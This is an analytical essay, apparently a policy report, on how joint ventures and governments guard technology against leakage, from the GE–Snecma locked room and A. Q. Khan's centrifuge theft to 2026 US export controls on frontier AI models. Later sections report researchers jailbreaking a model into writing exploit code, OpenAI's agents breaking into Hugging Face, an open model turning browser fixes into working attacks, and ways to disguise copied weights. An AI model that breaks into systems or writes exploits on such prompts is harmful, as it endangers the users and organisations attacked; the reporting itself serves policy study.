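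Each arrangement has a drawback. Hitachi's sealed components made testing harder for Chinese engineers, whether or not the components contributed to the Wenzhou crash. A team that can't see another team's work will also miss mistakes where their work connects.

Rivals often choose to share less work. *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances* (Joanne Oxley and Rachelle Sampson, 2004) examined about 200 international research alliances among electronics and telecommunications equipment companies. Partners that competed directly were more likely to limit their alliance to research and leave out manufacturing and marketing, where partners see much more of each other's business. The usual advice was to form an equity joint venture, because owners who share the profits have less reason to cheat. Oxley and Sampson argue that even shared ownership may not give rivals enough protection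 for extensive sharing.

The study recorded what managers chose, which is evidence of what they feared, but did not measure whether the narrower alliances leaked less. IBM's chip partners, who stopped at shared research, fit the pattern. Rival AI companies might similarly pretrain a model together and then each do their own reinforcement learning. Much of the ability of OpenAI's o1 and o3 came from that stage, so such a project would keep a lot of valuable know-how separate.

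Companies also divide work internally. In *Conducting R&D in Countries with Weak Intellectual Property Rights Protection* (2006), Minyuan Zhao analysed the patents of 1,567 American companies to study why multinationals do research in countries where they can't rely on the courts. Patents list the earlier patents they build on, so she could see whether later work on an invention came from the same company or from others. Companies built more on their own inventions when those inventions came from countries with weak protection. Companies that did research in such countries also had more closely linked technologies overall.

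Zhao argues that a company can safely develop part of a technology in Beijing or Bangalore if that part is worth little without other parts the company keeps elsewhere. A local competitor may hire the engineer who invented it and still have nothing to sell. But companies with closely linked technologies may have been more willing to go to such places, so the patents can't prove that managers designed the links as protection. The approach also requires one company to hold all the parts, which no partner in a joint venture does.

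### GE, Snecma and the locked room

The engine venture between General Electric and the French company Snecma is the best example of partners dividing a product so that each could keep its own part. Snecma, which was state-owned and had mostly built military engines, proposed an airliner engine to GE in April 1970, as Kennedy (2019) recounts in *'Bowled Over With A Feather'*, a history on GE's own website. GE planned to contribute a core derived from the F101, the engine of the B-1 bomber, which the US Air Force was still developing.

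The core is the hottest and most demanding part of a jet engine. A high-pressure compressor squeezes the air, a combustor burns fuel in it, and a high-pressure turbine takes enough energy from the hot gas to drive the compressor. The fan and the low-pressure parts are also hard to make, but many more companies could do it.

In 1972 the Nixon administration refused GE an export licence. George Shultz, the Treasury secretary, objected that the licence would give a foreign government critical technology, developed with American public money, years before the B-1 entered service. The Pentagon also worried that the technology would reach Russia, according to FlightGlobal. Another concern was that American jobs would go to France.

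GE came back in early 1973 with a compromise, which Peter Flanigan, the president's assistant for international economic affairs, described to Nixon in a memo, *Revised Proposal for Export of the B–1 Bomber Engine to France*. GE would not export a core until late 1974 and would take charge of fitting the whole engine together, and the most sensitive tests would be in the United States. The Defense Department still found the physical protection inadequate and wanted a formal agreement between the two governments. It would have preferred an all-American engine, but the project would cost about $350 million, and neither GE nor its rival Pratt & Whitney would pay for one alone.

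The government also wanted to recover the roughly $100 million it had spent on the part of the F101 that GE meant to use. GE offered $20,000 for each engine sold, or about $80 million on its forecast of roughly 4,000 engines. The Defense Department asked for $100 million, half of it in advance. Flanigan advised Nixon to accept GE's terms on condition that France signed an agreement on physical security. Shultz, who had defended the refusal, agreed. After meeting the French president, Georges Pompidou, in Iceland, Nixon approved the licence on 4 June 1973, subject to the security agreement and an understanding that France would not seek new European tariffs on American aircraft.

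GE built the engine cores in the United States and shipped them to Snecma's plant in France, where they were kept in a locked room that not even Snecma's president could enter. Snecma's staff brought the front and rear sections to the room, and GE's employees attached them to the core. The assembled engine then came out for finishing. To check that the arrangement was holding, an American official only had to inspect the door and the access list.

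For the engineers, the arrangement depended on a precise description of the core's boundary. Snecma had to know how air would leave the core and how the parts would join, but not how GE shaped a turbine blade. *CFM56 Turbofan Engines*, an early engineering paper on the venture, treats control of these interfaces and the security rules as parts of the same management task.

GE and Snecma founded CFM International in September 1974 with equal shares. The venture's structure also helps each parent protect its secrets. According to a FlightGlobal article in a sponsored series for CFM's fiftieth anniversary, the venture has practically no staff or assets. Each parent pays its own people, owns the rights to its own sections of the engine, and bears its own costs without disclosing them to the other. They split the revenue. Because neither parent needs the other's accounts to work out its share,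 neither has a financial reason to pry into how the other builds its half.

GE's core technology seems to have stayed with GE for a long time. Some years into the venture, when Snecma was developing its own M88 fighter engine, an assessment from National Academies Press found its CFM56 work up to American standards but identified gaps in its technology. The gaps were particularly in advanced compressors, combustors and high-temperature turbines, the parts that make up a core. The assessment predicted that the M88 would perform below the latest American fighter engines and run some eight to ten years behind them.

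Snecma had these gaps before it met GE, so the assessment can't show how much would have leaked without the locked room. Snecma did eventually learn to make cores. In 2004 it formed another equal venture, with the Russian company NPO Saturn, to power a Russian airliner, and this time Snecma built the core while its partner built the low-pressure section. Thirty years had passed since the American licence, and Snecma had its own military engine programme to learn from. I know of no public evidence that it took the technology from GE.

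The strict rules loosened over time. According to FlightGlobal, engineers at the two companies are now open with each other about technology, though GE still assembles the cores and ships them to France. By then the partners had built tens of thousands of engines together, and both stood to lose a great deal from a dispute.

An AI model is harder to divide because training adjusts all the weights together, so no section of the finished file is one partner's own work. Partners could more easily divide the stages of the work. One could pretrain the model at its own site and run it for the others inside a guarded system that accepts their data and tests and returns only results. This would resemble the locked room, but the other partners would miss out on the know-how that many of them join to get.

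### A. Q. Khan and the subcontractor

Urenco had a stricter written rule than GE and Snecma, and it suffered a far worse loss. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up the company under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to enrich uranium for power stations using centrifuges. The same machines, run for longer, can make material for nuclear weapons, so the three governments kept the designs secret, and all three had to agree before a citizen of any other country could see them.

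Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in the Netherlands and Belgium, joined the Amsterdam engineering firm FDO in May 1972. FDO belonged to Werkspoor, a private contractor to Urenco's Dutch partner, UCN, according to an extract from David Albright's book on the Simon & Schuster website. Khan's employer was therefore only indirectly connected to the treaty. Within a week he was visiting UCN's plant at Almelo. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer 2005) records that his employers allowed this although he had no clearance to go there.

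Late in 1974 Khan translated documents on the German partner's more advanced centrifuges into Dutch for UCN, and he had unsupervised access to the documents for 16 days. *Part 1* (2021), a reading of a British government file on the affair, adds that he took papers home, where his wife helped with the translation, and that staff saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area. He also asked colleagues to photograph drawings for him.

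The file is inconsistent about his clearance. In one place he is cleared only for "restricted" documents and receives secret ones through a misunderstanding, and in another he is cleared for secret work. Either way, nobody told the joint commission through which the three governments approved foreign staff, and the Dutch later forced a security officer to retire for that failure. The vetting also covered access to classified papers and was never meant to keep nuclear technology from other countries.

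India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. FDO moved him off centrifuge work in October 1975, after the Dutch authorities became worried. On 15 December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers of parts and materials. Pakistan enriched uranium for the first time in April 1978, less than two and a half years later. Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

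The list of suppliers may have been as useful as the drawings, because Pakistan could buy parts from companies that already knew how to make them. It ordered 6,200 steel tubes, probably for centrifuges, and Khan visited the factory that produced them. He could still travel to the Netherlands because few people understood what he had done until 1979. He also kept writing to Urenco's staff and contractors for more information.

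Accounts differ on how much the Dutch knew. The British file contains no grounds for suspecting Khan of collecting information before 1975. Laufer reports that Dutch intelligence began watching him soon after he joined FDO, because he asked about matters outside his work, and that American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that surveillance could continue. If Laufer is right, Dutch intelligence had a reason to keep Khan away from the German documents before UCN gave them to him.

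Britain learned very little at the time. In January 1980 Tam Dalyell, a Labour MP, asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had taken four years to tell her government about the breach, according to Hansard (1980), the parliamentary record. She replied that a confidential Dutch report examined how well Dutch officials had understood what Khan was doing, but that she couldn't discuss its findings. The Dutch parliament received a censored version. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch site on the history of nuclear power, the public version left out one of the most advanced designs Khan had obtained, and the full report came out only in 2005, through a broadcaster's investigation.

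The courts had no effect on Khan. A Dutch court sentenced him in absentia to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction two years later because he had not received a proper summons, and prosecutors dropped the case.

After the affair, the three governments' joint committee tightened the monitoring of Urenco's security rules and required regular reports from each country's security authorities (Hansard, 1979). An MP wanted the British government to take part in the monitoring itself, which seems to me a better idea. The treaty's rule was sound, but it failed because Britain and West Germany could not check who was working as a translator in the Netherlands. An AI project would have the same gap at a company hired to clean data, test models or run the computing cluster, whose staff may see as much as the partners do.

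### Centrifuges as closed units

When Urenco later built an enrichment plant in New Mexico, it supplied the American operators with working centrifuges but not the designs. McGoldrick calls this "black-boxed" supply and reports that Russia provided centrifuges to China on similar terms.

Urenco also moved its centrifuge know-how into a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and a 2005 treaty allowed Areva to buy half of ETC. ETC designs and makes the centrifuges, while Urenco and Areva use them under licence (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). According to McGoldrick, Areva thus became half-owner of a company whose classified designs it could not see. Most joint ventures give their owners a right to see such information.

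The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, has since written closed supply into its rules. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2016) commits suppliers of established enrichment technology to withhold design and manufacturing knowledge as far as practicable and to seek terms that don't let the buyer copy the plant. They may share what regulators need and what safe installation requires. They should also check that the buyer's security is at least as good as their own.

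The rules are looser for partners than for customers. Members of a joint enrichment enterprise may share the designs with each other if they agree to. Companies from different countries may also develop an unproven method together openly, as long as they restrict outsiders' access before deploying a prototype. An AI project could similarly share methods freely during small experiments and restrict access before the large training run. A partner that left early would still know the methods, but it wouldn't have the evidence that they work at full scale.

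There is no publicly known case of someone copying a centrifuge through one of Urenco's closed plants. That is encouraging, but the buyers McGoldrick lists could already enrich uranium and had less to gain from copying. By 2013, however, China was running centrifuges of its own design at Lanzhou, where it also had Russian machines. China had studied centrifuges for decades, and outsiders can't tell whether having the Russian ones helped.

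The New Mexico plant also tested a field-of-use clause. A 1992 agreement limited the Americans' use of the plant's technology, its enriched uranium and any weapon-usable material they made with that uranium, such as plutonium, to "peaceful, non-explosive purposes". In 2012 a member of Congress asked whether the uranium could fuel reactors that also make tritium, a gas that increases the yield of American warheads. Todd Garvey of the Congressional Research Service answered the question in *Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility*.

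Garvey found two defensible readings of the clause. On the broad reading, fuelling a reactor that makes tritium, a warhead ingredient, counts as using the uranium for weapons. But the same logic might forbid selling fuel to an ordinary power station if its electricity reached a military base. On the narrow reading, the clause covers the enriched uranium and any weapon-usable material made from it, and tritium doesn't legally belong in that category. The agreement only obliged the governments to consult if they disagreed. The Department of Energy adopted the broad reading anyway, and said only American uranium enriched with American technology could be used to make tritium.

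So the clause worked, but chiefly because the party it bound chose to be careful. Anyone who drafts a similar clause for an AI model will face the same problem with indirect uses. If the contract bars military use of the model "and of any model trained on its outputs", a partner could still have the model write software that a second, unrelated military system runs on. Drafters can write wider clauses, though these also restrict more ordinary business. Garvey points to an agreement between Australia and the United States on laser enrichment that restricts any material produced using the shared facilities.

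### Destroying the weights on exit

A partner that leaves a project normally has to return or destroy what it received and certify in writing that it has done so. These certificates can be unreliable. In 2015 Facebook learned that a researcher had passed data on many of its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. It demanded that both delete the data and accepted their written assurances. In March 2018 the *New York Times* reported that copies still existed and that its journalists had seen some of them. Cambridge Analytica said it had deleted the data.

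Unlike Facebook, inspectors of a uranium plant can detect missing material by comparing the uranium that went in with the product and waste that came out. Copying a file leaves nothing missing, so this check doesn't work for model weights. The departing partner could delete the weights from its cluster while an inspector watches and still have a working copy on another drive. To trust the deletion, the inspector would need a record of every copy made since the project began, including backups and the checkpoints saved during training.

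The inspector can't reliably search for the file either. Computers identify files by a short code calculated from their contents, and changing a single weight changes the code. The partner could also store each weight in half a byte, which would shrink a trillion-weight model to about 500 gigabytes and keep most of its ability. It could fine-tune the model until few weights matched the original, or distil it into a new one. A contract can forbid all of these, but enforcing it requires someone to recognise the altered model. Developers can train a hidden response into each partner's copy, so that an unusual question produces an identifying answer. They can use this to identify a model offered to the public, but they can't question one that runs on a single server in a closed building.

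Controlling the decryption key is better than controlling the file. If the partner has held only encrypted weights on protected chips, the owner can stop sending the key when the partnership ends, which makes every encrypted copy useless. The owner then relies on black-box supply instead of the partner's promise. This fails if anyone has ever extracted the key or the decrypted weights, and it offers little to partners who train the model together.

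The owner's control of the key also makes an honest partner dependent on the owner's server, and many countries would join a project to escape that kind of dependence. If a partner insists on a copy that works without the server, the owner has to trust the partner to honor its duty to destroy that copy.

### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Record in industry | Nearest AI equivalent | What would defeat it |
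|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality clause | Did not stop thefts from Micron; records of downloads later helped to prove them | The same clause, extended to training logs and failed experiments | Memory, or a residuals clause |
| Field-of-use or territory clause | Kawasaki never enforced its clause; the peaceful-use clause in New Mexico held because the US government read it strictly | A ban on military use or on training other models | Private use on the partner's own servers |
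| Ownership of results | Simple at CFM, where each parent owns its own sections; bitter between IBM and GlobalFoundries | Rights divided by component, with the code's history as evidence | Constant rewriting of shared code, or the sale of a partner |
| Limits on hiring | Did not bind outsiders such as SK Hynix; often hard to enforce | A ban on poaching project staff while the work lasts | Local law and companies outside the project |
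| Audit | Britain learned of Khan's access four years late | Access logs that no single partner can alter | A subcontractor the auditors never visit |
| Arbitration | Little public record, because cases are private | An emergency order to suspend access | Copying before the order, or a state that ignores it |
| Return or destruction on exit | Hygon kept the design it had licensed; certificates did not settle the Cambridge Analytica case | Deleting the weights and withdrawing the key | One unrecorded copy |
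| Black-box supply | No known copying through Urenco's closed plants; Hitachi's sealed parts made testing harder | Access through an interface, or encrypted weights on protected chips | Distillation, or a host that opens the server |
| Split tasks | GE's core apparently stayed with GE for decades | One partner trains the model and the others supply data and tests | Engineers who need the whole model to fix it, or a partner's own research |
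| Separate sites and staff | Worked in the CFM locked room; Sugita copied files in a factory that Toshiba and SanDisk shared | Separate clusters and a short list of people with access to weights | Deadlines, and contractors who are not on the list |

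## Government control over shared models

GE built its locked room because the US government had refused it an export licence. A government can refuse permission for a joint project, grant it with conditions, as the United States did for GE, or withdraw it years later, as the United States did with AMD's partners in the Hygon venture. The partners' contract can't prevent this. It usually excuses a party from doing what the law forbids, so a company that obeys such an order may owe its partner nothing.

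In June 2026 the US government used these powers against an AI model. It was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The model belonged to one company, but many of its users and some of its developers were foreign, so the episode is a fair guide to how such an order would affect a shared model.

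### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected organisations that use it to defend software. Within three days the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

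The two sides disagree about what came next, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the weakness minor and said other public models had it too.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

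Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, Americans included, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An account normally includes an email address and a payment card, neither of which proves citizenship. Many requests also come through other companies' software, so Anthropic can't see who is behind them. Older models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Access returned in stages:

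| Date in 2026 | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | None | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | General public | Approved US organisations, with talks about adding others |

The letter of 26 June also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June a third letter ended the licence requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding work. Anthropic promised the government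 earlier access to new models, and staff and computing power for joint testing, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic also reported that every other model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, the order denied foreign hackers almost nothing they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government's retreat after one change to the safeguards is hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable.

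OpenAI accepted a limit on its models without being ordered to. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) reports that on 26 June a developer launched its next models to a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request and shared the partners' names with officials. It doesn't name the developer, but the description matches OpenAI and its GPT-5.6. The company called this a short-term step and expected to widen access within weeks. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) states that the administration extended its restrictions to GPT-5.6. That blurs the legal difference between a request and an order, since OpenAI could have refused a request without committing an offence. Anthropic's two-week experience, though, had given it a strong reason to agree.

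### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, in the Export Administration Regulations, lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular item if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

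These "is informed" letters are confidential and take effect without public consultation. Commerce had often used them to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. It had never used one to exclude all foreigners, including Britons and Canadians.

A customer who sends a question to a model and reads the answer has probably not received an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no code or technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

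Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, in which Commerce could argue that access amounts to release because customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But engineers can also, with effort, work out a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. Yet the regulations allow companies to give object code to foreigners inside the United States without treating it as an export to their home countries. If the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why it should make access to Fable one.

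An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, leaving a court little reason to decide the question.

These doubts would not help a joint project much, because they mainly concern customers. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export control law, since they are the technology itself. Engineers who train a model together handle its weights, code and test results every day, so it would be very hard to argue that they have received nothing.

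### What a deemed export means for a mixed team

US law treats sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreigners. For example, if an American engineer in San Francisco explains a controlled training method to a French colleague on a work visa, the law treats it as an export to France.

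The same idea applies abroad. If the French engineer goes home with a licence to use the method and explains it to an Indian colleague in Paris, that is a "deemed reexport" to India. A joint laboratory in Europe could therefore break American law even if no American took part in the conversation.

Normally this has little effect on AI companies, because most of what their engineers know is not on a control list and needs no licence for most nationalities. The June letter changed that in one evening. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use the models their colleagues were trying to fix. Rozenshtein had warned that controls on weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to solve the problem.

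Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban would lock most engineers out of the models they build. That conclusion is too strong, because many foreign-born engineers have become citizens or permanent residents. But excluding even a much smaller share would leave gaps in most teams.

The effect on a multinational laboratory would be far worse. Suppose 200 engineers work at a European site, 20 of them Americans from a US partner company. If a letter like Lutnick's covered technology that the US partner had brought, only those 20 could work with it. The laboratory might also struggle to comply, since EU law generally forbids employers to treat workers from other member states differently because of their nationality.

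The partners could prepare for this by keeping American background technology in a few separate components, so that work on everything else could continue. They could also ask for a licence covering named nationalities before the project starts. Neither step would bind a later commerce secretary. An agreement between governments, like the one on physical security that Nixon required from France, would be more reliable, especially if it included a notice period.

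### The rule of November 2026

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November controls access to chips instead of models. Companies headquartered in China could not freely buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent them in data centres elsewhere, and the rule closes that loophole (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is based there.

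"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip power, at one data centre or several linked ones. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

760 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 10²⁵ operations in a year

A Chinese customer that stayed under the limit at one site could train a respectable model, but only slowly. Splitting the work across several networked sites wouldn't help, because the rule would count them together.

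The licence requirement still applies after the chips are sold. If a Chinese group bought one of the partners in a European project, the operator of the shared cluster might need a licence to keep serving that partner. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists a further requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. A Brazilian laboratory would need a licence to build its own cluster, while an American cloud company building one in Brazil would mostly just have to report the shipment.

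The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule was the first US rule to put model weights on the export control list, under the entry 4E091. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it also applied to some weights that foreigners produced outside the United States on equipment covered by American controls. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, companies from the United States and certain allied countries could still export such weights to most places, and models weaker than the best open ones were exempt.

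The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), notes that the rule was never enforced. Morrison Foerster confirms that the rescission removes entry 4E091, so no entry on the list now covers model weights as such. A company can generally send them to a partner in an allied country without a licence unless BIS writes to forbid it. The loss is smaller than it looks because, by Jared Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below 10²⁶ operations, so the old threshold would have missed them.

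A published threshold had the advantage that partners could work out before signing whether their model would need a licence, whereas they learn a limit set by letter only when the letter arrives.

### Limits on investment, and China's own licences

Export controls cover what an American partner shows or sends, while a US Treasury rule in force since January 2025 covers its investments. The rule forbids Americans to buy a stake in a Chinese company that develops AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or to form a joint venture with a Chinese partner to develop such models. The limit is 10²⁴ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and the ban applies at any size to models meant for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use. For other models above 10²³ operations, investors need only notify the Treasury. In December 2025 Congress put the programme into law and gave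 the Treasury until early 2027 to write new regulations.

The ban covers equity joint ventures wherever the partners set them up, so moving the company to Singapore would not avoid it. A joint development agreement with no new company and no shares probably falls outside the ban, though export controls would still apply to the technology.

China has comparable powers over its own companies. Its commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. In 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, the ministries added personalised recommendation and several AI techniques for processing speech and text. To export a technology that needs a licence, a company must get official consent before it starts substantive negotiations and the licence itself before the signed contract can take effect. Technical services and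 transfers of know-how count as exports, so the rules would apply to joint development as well as to a sale.

China's Export Control Law of 2020 also covers handing a controlled item to a foreigner, much like the American deemed-export rule. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would review Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that its Chinese founders had moved to Singapore, partly to check whether the deal complied with technology export rules. A Chinese-American AI laboratory would need the consent of both governments, and either could end it.

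### Why licences are both stronger and riskier than contracts

An export order works much faster than a lawsuit. Toshiba waited about six years for its settlement, whereas Lutnick's letter removed every foreign user from Fable within hours. An order can also apply to a subcontractor or a departing engineer's next employer, neither of which signed the contract. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives an export lawyer's case for acting first and judging the technical evidence later. This approach is sound for a truly dangerous capability, because an unnecessary pause means losing a few weeks of use, while nobody can undo the leak of a model's weights.

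The order worked because Anthropic controlled the servers that ran the model. Washington could not have switched off a copy of the weights held by a European partner. Partners who fear being cut off want their own copy for that reason, but copies outside US control also make a leak harder to contain.

The June order gave allies more reason for that fear. CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on transatlantic relations, concluded that the order hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Graylin and Rosenwasser point to three rival models that their makers promoted as free of American control. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, Rio de Janeiro's city government released a model a day later, and the third came from the Japanese company Sakana. The releases are better evidence of marketing than of new national policies,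 since training a model takes much longer than a day or two. Abecassis and colleagues had also published their proposal for bridge powers seven months before the order, which then brought about a risk they had described.

The way the government decided made matters worse. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). American policy had also been moving in the other direction, as BIS had eased its review of licences for selling certain advanced chips to China in January. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, found it absurd to allow such sales while barring Britain from American models. Partners can plan around strict rules much more easily than around a letter that gives no reasons. Rozenshtein wants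 Congress to set standards and a process for such decisions. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary use of that power.

Even an ally that builds its own model won't fully escape American control. Europe's largest AI clusters run on American chips, and AMD is one of EFAI's partners. Under the November rule, US controls still apply worldwide to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, and the commerce secretary can add countries to the list of those that need licences. Installed chips would keep working after a cut-off, which would give the ally time to respond, but it could struggle to replace them or add more.

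### Weights that anyone can download

US export licensing cannot control a model once its developer has published the weights, because the regulations do not apply to technology that its owner has made available to the public without restriction. The Diffusion Rule exempted published weights for the same reason. Encryption software posed a similar problem in 1995, when MIT Press printed the source code of the program PGP as a book. Anyone could legally send the book abroad, but exporting the same code on a disk required a licence.

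Washington also cannot control what others publish. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). A 2025 article in Just Security argued that controls on open models would be porous and could reduce US influence.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate, but controlling them restricts training a model far more than using one. At one byte per weight, K3 fits on three servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each. Those 24 chips are about 3% of the November rule's threshold, so a group that wanted K3's help with a cyberattack could rent them and stay well below the threshold.

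A government can therefore contain an open model only before its release. A member government alarmed by EUROPA's test results would have to persuade the consortium or the Commission to hold the model back, or use its own law to stop publication.

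## Whether the comparison with cars, trains and chips holds

Locked rooms, audits and export licences are worth their cost only if a joint AI project would otherwise leak something that matters. Most of the evidence that it would comes from other industries. As an argument, the worry has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Cross-border ventures moved technology beyond what its owners had sold.
2. Joint AI development resembles those ventures in the ways that matter.
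3. What would move in an AI project is dangerous.
4. The partner would not soon have it anyway.
5. Safeguards would not stop it.
6. Therefore, joint AI development would spread dangerous capabilities.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true of the same thing. In the car ventures, partners picked up unwritten skill, but the most dangerous thing in an AI project is a file of weights. Evidence that skill spread between carmakers therefore doesn't show that weights would leak from a joint AI project.

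### How much moved beyond the sale

A sceptic could accept every figure from the older industries and still think that little leaked. China's train builders bought the blueprints and training that helped them most. Joint ventures explain only 8.3% of the improvement in the Chinese partners' own cars, and the learning took about a decade to show. Chip companies did lose secrets, but court records don't show how often.

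Those averages might reassure a carmaker, but they are less useful when one bad case can outweigh all the others. At Urenco, a single translator at a subcontractor gave Pakistan the means to enrich uranium. The 8.3% also excludes gains to the wider industry. Bucknall and colleagues write that American firms' ventures in China significantly boosted China's technology industry, most clearly in semiconductors. However, they rely on industry histories and offer no measurement, and SMIC owed at least as much to hiring TSMC's engineers as to such ventures. The premise therefore holds, but mostly for know-how, which spread slowly and through people.

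### Four differences from the older industries

The most obvious difference is that copied weights can be run the same day, so the slow progress of the car and train makers does not show how fast weights would spread. The files that Micron's engineers took to UMC and the centrifuge drawings that Khan copied are closer precedents, though using them still required a factory.

AI developers rely on secrets instead of patents, but this weakens the comparison less than it seems to, because the car partners traded almost no patents and chip makers also keep their manufacturing recipes secret.

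AI methods change far faster than engines do. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls about 59,000-fold in ten years (3¹⁰). A partner that took as long as the Chinese carmakers to absorb a method would master it only after others had abandoned it. AI engineers would surely learn faster, since they share code and the logs of every experiment.

The political difference is the one that most favours allied projects. China capped foreign ownership and chose state-owned partners because it wanted the technology, while no government set up EFAI to take technology from another member. But Urenco and the Toshiba and SanDisk factory weren't set up to take technology either, and both lost secrets to outsiders. A friendly purpose makes deliberate copying by a partner less likely, but it doesn't stop an engineer from taking secrets to a better job. It may even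 expose more knowledge, as in China, where more spread once the state relaxed its demands.

The comparison is therefore fair for know-how, which people take with them when they leave, in AI as in chips. But it is a poor guide to the risk from sharing model weights, which it understates.

### Whether what moves is dangerous

Much of what partners would share in an AI project, such as a better way to clean Finnish text, could hardly hurt anyone. Even hacking ability can be used for defence. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because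 attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its defences.

An experiment from October 2026 supports Papadatos. The developers of the Firefox browser publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, so anyone can study the fix and work out the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Users would still have been exposed even though Firefox's developers had already found and repaired the flaws.

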